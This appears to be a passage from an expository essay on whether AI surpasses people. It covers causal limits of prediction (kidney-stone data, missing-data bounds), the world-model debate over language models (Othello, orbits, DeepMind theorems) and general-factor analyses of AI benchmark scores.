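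Nobody knows exactly which features these networks use, so people can't yet copy them the way they can copy Burgess's checklist. That makes the networks a better example of a machine surpassing people. The tasks are odd, since a doctor can normally learn a patient's sex from the notes. The result about race is mainly a warning that a network trained to detect disease might use race as a shortcut, and a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice.

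Trials of image programs in ordinary medicine tend to test them alongside doctors. The largest in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, included more than 100,000 women. A program marked suspicious areas on their mammograms and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most could be read by one radiologist instead of the usual two. In results published in 2025, screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with two radiologists and no program, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. A follow-up in 2026 found that cancers appearing between screening rounds were no more common in the group with the program. Much of what the program did was sorting, which replaced work that had taken up a good deal of specialists' time, although critics treat sorting as a trivial ability. Because the trial compared radiologists with and without the program, it does not show how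 the program would have done alone.

### When a good prediction gives bad advice

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions about causes. The lowest level, seeing, covers what one fact suggests about another. The second, doing, covers what would happen if somebody changed something. The highest, imagining, covers what would have happened to a particular person if things had gone differently. Meehl's formulas answer questions about seeing, and people easily mistake the answers for advice about what to do.

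Data from a 1986 British study of two kidney stone treatments show how this can go wrong. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture.

| | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better for small stones and for large ones, but worse overall. This is possible because large stones are harder to treat and doctors mostly used A for them. Three-quarters of the patients who had A had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of those who had B.

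Suppose a formula knows only which treatment each patient had. It will correctly predict more successes among patients who had B, because having B is a sign of a small stone. Yet a hospital that switched everyone to B on the strength of this prediction would cure fewer people. To estimate the effect of giving everyone the same treatment, we have to apply each success rate to the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 51 per cent had small stones and 49 per cent had large ones, so the estimates are

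A for everyone: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

B for everyone: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

This calculation is right only if stone size is the one thing that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. We can't tell from the table whether that is true, or even whether the patients should have been split into groups. Suppose the same numbers described two drugs that work by lowering blood pressure, and the rows divided patients by their blood pressure after treatment. The split would then hide part of each drug's effect, so the bottom row would be the better guide and the right decision would be the opposite one.

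Correlations alone do not settle which treatment to choose, so a critic who says that machines only find correlations has a good point here. But a doctor who had only the table would be no better off. People can settle the question because they know that the size of a stone comes before the treatment, or because they run a randomized experiment. Pearl's distinction does not rule out a machine using such knowledge or running such an experiment. Whether language models already go beyond correlation is a separate question.

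Even a perfect experiment leaves many questions at the third level unanswered, such as whether A would have cured the patients whom B failed. If the patients with small stones who had A were otherwise like those who had B, then out of 100 such patients, B would fail about 13.3 and A about 6.9. At most 6.9 of the 13.3 would have failed with A too, so A would have cured at least 6.4 of them, or 48 per cent. If the two treatments fail different people, A would have cured them all. Studying more patients of the same kind would not narrow this range, because nobody ever sees what both treatments do to the same stone.

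### Data that nobody has

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use such gaps in data to test what greater intelligence could achieve. Their simplest example is an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people the pollsters contacted replied, and 54.4 per cent of those who did supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 per cent, if none of them supported him, to 99.4 per cent, if all of them did. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't reply, so contacting ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow it.

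Only a different kind of data or an assumption can narrow the range. Pollsters usually assume that, after adjusting for things like age and education, people who don't reply resemble those who do. Dominitz and Manski find this hard to believe and prefer weaker assumptions. For example, if support for Trump among people who didn't reply were within 5 percentage points of his support among those who did, his share would lie between about 49.5 and 59.3 per cent. But it is hard to know whether 5 points is reasonable.

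Parole boards cannot observe how prisoners who stayed in prison would have behaved outside, and universities cannot observe how rejected applicants would have done on the course. A formula trained on the people who were released or admitted may be wrong about the others, and its record of success will not show these errors.

The limit applies to any decision-maker, so it cannot by itself show that machines will never surpass people. It does count against the idea that enough intelligence could work out anything from the data it already has. Dominitz and Manski also claim that machines built on current methods will not choose credible assumptions better than people do. Their main evidence is that published machine-learning methods generally fill gaps in data with the same doubtful assumption that pollsters make. This is stronger evidence about common practice than about how well an AI model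 could reason about why the data are missing, since they did not test people and AI models on the same problems. They also allow that a different kind of AI might find an approach no person has imagined.

Part of the disagreement comes from what they mean by intelligence, which is broadly the ability to draw up a realistic list of the ways the world might be, without ruling out real possibilities or ignoring good evidence. They do not count computing power as intelligence, and say that a calculator is a device people use, not something smarter than its users. Burgess's checklist has none of the ability they describe, yet it did better on its narrow question than people who had some.

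### Prediction without goals or plans

A formula can therefore predict better than people without choosing goals, making plans or noticing changes in its situation. Only the failure to notice changes affects its accuracy, and only when circumstances change. Goals and plans would not have helped Burgess's checklist predict who would reoffend.

A formula's lack of goals matters more when people act on its predictions, because they have to supply the goal themselves. A parole board must decide how many new crimes it would accept in order to release more people who would not commit any, and the formula does not determine that number. The formula also cannot resist if the board stops using it, or seek another way to influence the board's decisions, so most warnings about superintelligence are not about systems that only predict better than people.

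However, a simple rule can be enough to turn a predictor into something that acts. The DeepMind chess network that plays without search needs only a rule to pick the move it rates highest. This works because its training data covered every legal move, but hospital records contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors chose, and may omit the reasons for those choices. A program that picked the treatment with the higher success rate in the bottom row of the kidney-stone table would choose B.

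## Language models: statistical patterns or models of the world?

Critics now direct the complaint about correlations mostly at language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Like Burgess's method, these programs learn from statistics, but they use trillions of words. Whether they learn anything beyond statistics depends on what their training rewards, and researchers can partly check by examining their internal workings.

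### How a language model learns

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. In training, the text is something a person has already written, so the right answer is known. The model's penalty for each token is

penalty = −ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If p was 0.9 the penalty is 0.11, and if p was 0.01 it is 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

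The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so the training target is entirely statistical. But matching those frequencies can require more than counting words. Suppose a text ends with "4,817 times 369 equals". Hardly anyone has written that calculation down, so a record of which words follow which won't supply the answer. A model that gives a high probability to the right digits must have some way of multiplying.

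Developers then train the model further with rewards. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be another network trained to predict what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, a check that the answer is right or the code runs. In a common version, the algorithm makes answers that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed and each success earns one point, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25.

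A model can learn solutions this way that no person ever wrote. It also learns from the results of its own actions, so its evidence is no longer limited to seeing, the lowest of Pearl's levels. "It only predicts the next word" fairly describes how a current model produces text, but leaves out part of how it learned to do so.

### Parrots and an octopus

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data based on how likely they are to go together, not on what they mean. Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), gave this objection its usual name, "stochastic parrots". Bender has kept to this view, most recently in *The AI Con* (2025), a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

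Bender and Alexander Koller gave the reasoning in an earlier thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It has never seen anything on land. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that Bender and Koller expect the octopus to get through ordinary conversation but to give itself away on harder questions, such as how to build something from sticks to fight off a bear.

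This argument combines a definition of meaning with a forecast about performance. Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that a system with access only to the words therefore lacks understanding by definition. No test could change that conclusion, but the conclusion implies nothing about what the system can do. Only the forecast that the octopus will fail on harder questions matters for comparing machines with people.

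*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) rejects a testable version of the forecast's underlying claim: that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, ultimately explain everything a language model does. The strongest case for this claim is that a model's training text is so large that most questions resemble something in it, so the model could answer nearly all of them from surface patterns and fail only on truly new ones. The paper's evidence against the claim comes from tasks that resemble invented languages, where it argues that meaning explains the correct answers much better than surface patterns do.

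Another reply is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. Networks that learn from text represent each word as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Networks that learn from images do the same for pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that the two sets of embeddings are similar enough in structure for a mathematical transformation to match words with the right pictures. An octopus with its own experience of the sea could in principle try out transformations until the islanders' words matched things it knew.

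A critic can accept this and still object, as *Machines of Meaning* (2024) does, that word use reflects how people talk about the world, so patterns of use are easy to mistake for understanding. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, traces much of the disagreement to different criteria. Some people judge understanding by behaviour, some by a system's internal organisation, and others by its connection to the senses and to action. Only the last criterion rules out understanding in a text-only model from the start, while the other two leave the question open to investigation.

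### A network that learned the Othello board

The best-known investigation used a board game instead of language. In Othello, two players take turns to place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each square where a player had put a disc. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board.

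After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memory can't explain this, because the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. Only 0.02 per cent of that copy's predictions were illegal in games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training a much smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. Similar probes of an untrained model got about 26 per cent wrong, so the best probe's accuracy depended on what the model had learned in training.

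A probe may still find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore altered the model's activity in the middle of a calculation so that the probe would report, for example, a black disc on a square that really held a white one. If the model was using its record of the board, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 such cases, its list of legal moves had an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The average was 0.06 in another 1,000 cases where no legal game could reach the altered board, so the model can't have picked up those answers from similar games.

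Simple probes, which only add up weighted measurements of the model's activity, did badly in this study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes do work if they test whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. The model had a straightforward record of the board, but in different categories from those the researchers had first tried.

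These experiments show that predicting the next token can produce more than surface statistics. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because Othello has a few exact rules and the model was trained on 20 million games with no illegal moves. When Li and colleagues trained a model on about 112,000 games from human championships instead, 5 per cent of its predictions were illegal and the best probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of the squares. Chatbots learn from text that covers far more subjects, and much of it is mistaken.

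### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also answered questions Kepler's method could not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

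Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of the type used in chatbots to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance between them.

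In a larger version of the test, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula in the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The data were good enough to reveal the law, since the search found it in all five samples when the researchers replaced the network with a very simple method. That method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it estimated each force from the two most similar known cases.

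They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three chatbot models from 2025. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Anyone who guessed this could have calculated every missing value from a single known one, because the masses stay the same and doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Most of the models' answers were poor, although any of the three could have stated Newton's law on request. The test used only five solar systems and models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. It shows that a model can have a law in its training text and still fail to apply it where it is relevant.

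Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. Different orders of opening moves can lead to the same board, so they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained a network on 100 labelled examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two openings that end in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a chatbot-type network already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and one with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71. The network trained to predict moves was also more likely to confuse two different boards when they allowed the same legal moves, which suggests it had kept the information about the board it needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest.

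Other results in the same paper support the view that the network had learned something general about the board. The researchers trained networks to answer new questions about positions, and compared those that had already learned to predict moves with those that had no earlier training. The figures are for the chatbot-type network.

| Question about the board | Correct, starting from nothing | Correct, after learning to predict moves |
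|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

All this is compatible with what Li and colleagues found. Their network used its record of the board to predict legal moves, the task it had learned. Vafa and colleagues asked whether such a network would use that record for other tasks, and it seems to do so partly. People have incomplete models too. For example, someone who drives to work every day may be unable to draw a map of the route.

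### Can an agent succeed without a world model?

Researchers use "world model" for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them. In the Othello studies, the term mostly means a record of the current position. In the more demanding sense, which matters for planning, a world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what would follow from different actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about when an agent must have something like this.

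Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that has to make good decisions after its surroundings change, such as a doctor who moves to a new ward and must judge which patients are at risk. They assumed that a finite set of variables, linked by cause and effect, describes the world. They also assumed that the decision doesn't alter the variables that determine whether it was a good one, just as a forecast doesn't alter the weather, and that the best decision depends on how common different conditions are. The agent knows what has changed but, without any practice, must choose well after any of a very large set of changes, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value, and after random mixtures of these changes.

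Given these assumptions, anyone who could see all of the agent's choices could reconstruct the causes and effects that bear on its success, except in a few finely balanced cases. To see how, suppose that a doctor gains one point for flagging a patient who has an infection, loses one for flagging a patient who doesn't, and gets nothing for leaving a patient unflagged. If the doctor knows nothing else about the patients, the best rule is to flag them all when more than half the ward has the infection. Now imagine wards in which somebody has deliberately infected a share m of the patients and vaccinated the rest. If a fraction q of vaccinated patients catch the infection anyway, the share of the ward that has it is

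m + (1 − m)q

A perfect doctor starts flagging when this passes 0.5. If the doctor switches at m = 0.375, then the infection rate q must be (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2. If the doctor switches at m = 0.167 when the other patients are unvaccinated, the same calculation gives an infection rate of 0.4. We can therefore tell that the vaccine halves infections just from the points at which the doctor's decisions change.

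The proof uses such switching points to recover the whole network of causes. When the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may omit weak causes. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

Critics of correlation-finding can use the theorem to make their point precise. An agent with only correlations, like a doctor with only the kidney-stone table, could not adapt to every change. But language models also have other information. Text includes descriptions of experiments and explanations of how things work, and training by reward adds the results of a model's own attempts.

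*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that pursues many goals in a world whose rules stay the same. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see all of it, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions to choose from. A goal is to complete a sequence of up to n steps, or any one of several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

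Suppose that a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with an unknown probability P. We ask it to pull the lever 100 times, and let it choose between two ways to succeed: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is 0, a competent robot chooses "more than r". As we raise r, it eventually changes to "at most r". If the change comes at r = 30, the lever works about 30 per cent of the time. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, we could build a simulator of the robot's whole world. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each recovered probability is at most

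√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), but on goals of 1,000 steps, must have a model about as accurate. An agent that pursues long goals therefore needs accurate knowledge even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound for the agent with 100-step goals is 0.0047, almost five times P, so the agent could be competent and still have learned almost nothing about how likely the event is.

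The result does not cover agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely each action is to work, and Richens and colleagues proved that its choices need not reveal those probabilities. They also note that pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed world. An agent can plan well without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with either.

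### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems assume an agent that succeeds across a very wide range of situations. Nobody has shown that any language model does, and a finite set of tests could not show it for every goal or every change. The 2025 theorem also assumes a much simpler world than the real one, which no agent can see in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. The strict condition on success may not be necessary in practice, since Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals in a small simulated world.

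The 2025 theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses a world model to plan. A program could choose its actions by looking them up in an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. It would meet the theorem's condition, and we could reconstruct the rules of its world from its choices, although it would never predict anything. For any interesting world, the table would be too big to fit in a real computer. That is a good practical reason to expect a capable system to work differently, but it isn't part of the proof.

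The theorems make the dispute easier to settle. If language models contain no model of the world, even implicitly, they should fail at long and varied tasks, or when circumstances change in unfamiliar ways. If a language model kept succeeding in these cases, the claim that it has only surface patterns would be very hard to defend.

### From training to ability

A model that learns from correlations is not necessarily limited to correlating. The Othello model, for example, learned from lists of moves and ended up with a record of the board that it used. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) objects that the argument for such a limit may also apply too widely. Children learn a great deal from patterns in what they see and hear, and few people would conclude that they never understand anything.

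Doing well on familiar cases doesn't show that a system has a world model either, because a good stock of surface patterns would produce the same success. The orbit network made nearly perfect predictions but had no usable law of gravity. Better evidence comes from cases where surface patterns and a world model would give different answers, or from changing a network's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did.

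Like Burgess's checklist, a program that used only Kepler's ellipses could make one kind of prediction better than people can, without having a world model. But it couldn't predict where a spacecraft would go after firing its engines.

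## The general factor in test scores of people and of AI models

A single score for intelligence is easier to defend if different abilities tend to go together, and in people they do. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with how well they could tell musical notes apart. Children who did better on one of these tended to do better on the others. Spearman concluded that one general ability, g, contributes to all of them. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern in many sets of tests, populations and cultures. Researchers have also begun to apply Spearman's kind of statistics to AI models, with each model in place of a person and each benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in place of a mental test.

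### How to extract a general factor

We first put all the tests on a common scale. For each test, we subtract the average from everybody's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Every test then has an average of 0 and a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. Next, we find the weighted sum of the test scores that has the largest variance. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variance by doubling every weight. This weighted sum is called the first principal component, and researchers often use it as their measure of g.

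The calculation is easy when there are k tests and every pair has the same positive correlation, r. No test is then special, so the weights are all equal, at 1/√k. The variance of the plain sum of the tests is k, for the tests themselves, plus k(k − 1)r, for the correlations between them. The weights divide this by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. The k tests have a total variance of k, so the first component accounts for

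share of the variance = (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first component accounts for (1 + 3.6)/10, or 46 per cent, of the variance, and each of the other nine accounts for 6 per cent. Krakauer gives 40 to 60 per cent as the usual range for the first component in human studies. With k tests, its share is always at least 1/k, so even four unrelated tests would give 25 per cent. Percentages from long and short sets of tests are therefore not quite comparable.

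A strong general factor makes the choice of weights less important. If one judge counts only the first five of the ten tests and another only the last five, their rankings have a correlation of 25r/(5 + 20r), which is 0.77 when r is 0.4. The judges would agree about most people despite having no test in common, but would still disagree about a good many.

### A summary or a cause?

The general factor, g, summarizes test results well. Krakauer cites findings that it helps predict education, health and performance at work, and that g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. It is much less clear whether a single thing in the brain causes people's scores on different tests to correlate. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen later linked it to the speed or efficiency of the nervous system.

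In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent parts, and each test draws on 400 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 160 parts, because each part used in the first test has a 40 per cent chance of being used in the second. If all parts matter equally, the tests correlate at 160/400, or 0.4. Ten such tests produce a first component with 46 per cent of the variance, as before, although nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to g.

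Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help each other to grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and what the child reads makes the next science lesson easier to follow. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that initially unrelated abilities can become correlated in this way.

We can't tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right, since all of them predict much the same results. But the difference matters a lot for machines. If g has a single cause that engineers could reproduce, they might raise every ability at once by strengthening that cause. If Thomson was right, they could build a system with only some of the parts, and its abilities need not go together as a person's do.

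### General factors among AI models

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks, in the largest study of AI models that Krakauer mentions. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, more than is usual in people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

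Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what they measured "achievement" rather than intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Ilić and Gignac thought the benchmarks mostly tested the crystallised kind and found little evidence of the fluid kind. The difference matters for predicting how a model will do on a new job, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the model can do a familiar one.

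Krakauer's own study is much smaller but focuses more on time. It includes 19 models with results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. By the formula above, we would get this figure if every pair of benchmarks correlated at about 0.88. If ten benchmarks correlated this strongly and two judges each ranked the models on a different five, their rankings would correlate at 0.97. So for these models, it makes little difference how anyone weights the benchmarks.

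Much of this agreement could arise because newer models are better at everything. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary correlates with shoe size, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. To check for this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, which accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation, and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. These distances were still positively correlated between all the benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77 per cent of their variation. A model that is good for its date at one of these tasks therefore tends to be good for its date at the others.

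The dominant factor among language models could also reflect their size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a proxy for their number of weights, which has no counterpart in human samples. When Kearns used a statistical model that treats size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. This statistical model also described the results more simply than ordinary factor analysis did.

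The general factor in AI models is less mysterious than the human one, because we know at least one thing, model size, that raises nearly all of a model's scores together. The factor could still reflect a real general ability. Bigger models may, for example, learn more from the same text. But size may instead help with each task in a different way, and either explanation would produce a factor that rises with size.

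### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer thinks the factor peaked in early 2024 and then declined. The figures come from four of the five benchmarks.

| When the models came out | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies had all been making larger versions of the same kind of model, and then began to specialise, for instance by training some models to reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but the last figure is almost no evidence for it, and Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to test it. To check the result for the seven models of the middle period, Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores within each benchmark, which removes any real connection between benchmarks. The first component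 still reached 64 per cent or more in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a result more often.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the results on all five benchmarks and examined the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a score above zero on one benchmark must be offset by scores below zero on others. When five sets of scores add up to zero for every model and vary equally, their average correlation is −1/4 whether or not there is any tradeoff.

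The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic still correlates with programming. These pairs may reflect two narrower abilities beneath the general one, much as psychologists find narrower abilities beneath g in people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rates models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 benchmarks because no single benchmark stays useful for long. Current models get nearly everything right on a test that separated the models of 2023, and older models would all score close to zero on a test hard enough for current ones.

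The method is adapted from item response theory, which educators developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, it places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, then

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is larger for benchmarks that separate models more sharply. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.2. A model at 140 should score 12 per cent on it, a model at 150 should score 50 per cent, and a model at 160 should score 88 per cent. This has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, with benchmarks in place of opponents. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and values of a that best fit all the known results. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one show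 how much harder the new one is, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test.

Like a thermometer, any such scale needs two fixed points, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Epoch AI's list of record scores, OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored about 143, with a 90 per cent interval from 141 to 144, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored about 147. On the imaginary benchmark above, o3 would score about 35 per cent and GPT-5 50 per cent. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

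Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability that is useful for many tasks. It also warns that the index's values are meaningful only for comparing models with each other. An IQ score, by contrast, gives a person's position among other people, and a score of 150 is very rare. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index only because Epoch AI chose that number for it, and index scores don't measure how many people a model surpasses.

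### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of things a human mind can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) made this measurable by defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which nearly all major IQ tests now follow. The theory has three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025).

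Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points. They scored two models from OpenAI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
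| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. One sample question is about the plot of a film that the user showed the model the weekend before, and neither model could reliably carry what it had learned in one conversation into another. Users can partly compensate by giving a model a very long text, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this becomes expensive and fails on work that takes days or weeks. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its profile may not fit current models.

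The total depends on how one combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would also be reasonable. On the first three abilities alone, GPT-5 has 29 points out of 30. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares averages that penalise weaknesses more heavily, to different degrees. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero, because each scored zero on at least one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with 90 per cent overall could still have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

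IQ tests can reasonably report a single total because people rarely have profiles like these. Someone who got full marks in mathematics but couldn't remember anything from last week would probably be a neurological patient, and a doctor wouldn't use the total to describe them.

A model with full marks for every ability scores 100 per cent whatever the weights are, so the problem of weights disappears at that point. Such a model would be at least as good as a well-educated adult at everything on the list, which is close to dominance. The definition is therefore much clearer as a standard to reach than as a measure of how far a model is from reaching it. It also cannot show that a model is superhuman, because a model far better at mathematics than any person would still get 10 points for mathematics, the same as one that had only mastered the school and college material in the tests.

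### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

An IQ score comes from comparing a person's result with those of a large human sample:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − human average)/(human standard deviation)

Anyone can put a machine's score into this formula. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) did so and reported IQs from 85 to 121 for eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an IQ of 121 by this method and 81 by another. Reddy concludes that human categories of ability don't fit language models. The paper is weak evidence for this because it contradicts itself. According to its summary, the models got almost none of the knowledge questions exactly right, but its tables give every model a perfect score on them.

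A better reason to doubt that a machine's IQ means what a person's does is that it may not predict the machine's other abilities. For example, IQ tests often ask people to repeat a list of digits backwards. Few people care about this skill for its own sake, but it is useful in a test because people who are good at it tend to be good at other things. A language model can have the digits in front of it as it writes its answer, so the task is closer to copying than to remembering, and we may learn nothing about its other abilities even from a perfect score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel made the same point about IQ scores in general.

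*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition on the grounds that decades of work with people have shown how to give the tests consistently, but not that a test measures the same property in a machine or that scores mean the same thing for differently built models. It is also unclear what a fair test would allow. Krakauer compares testing a model without its usual software tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

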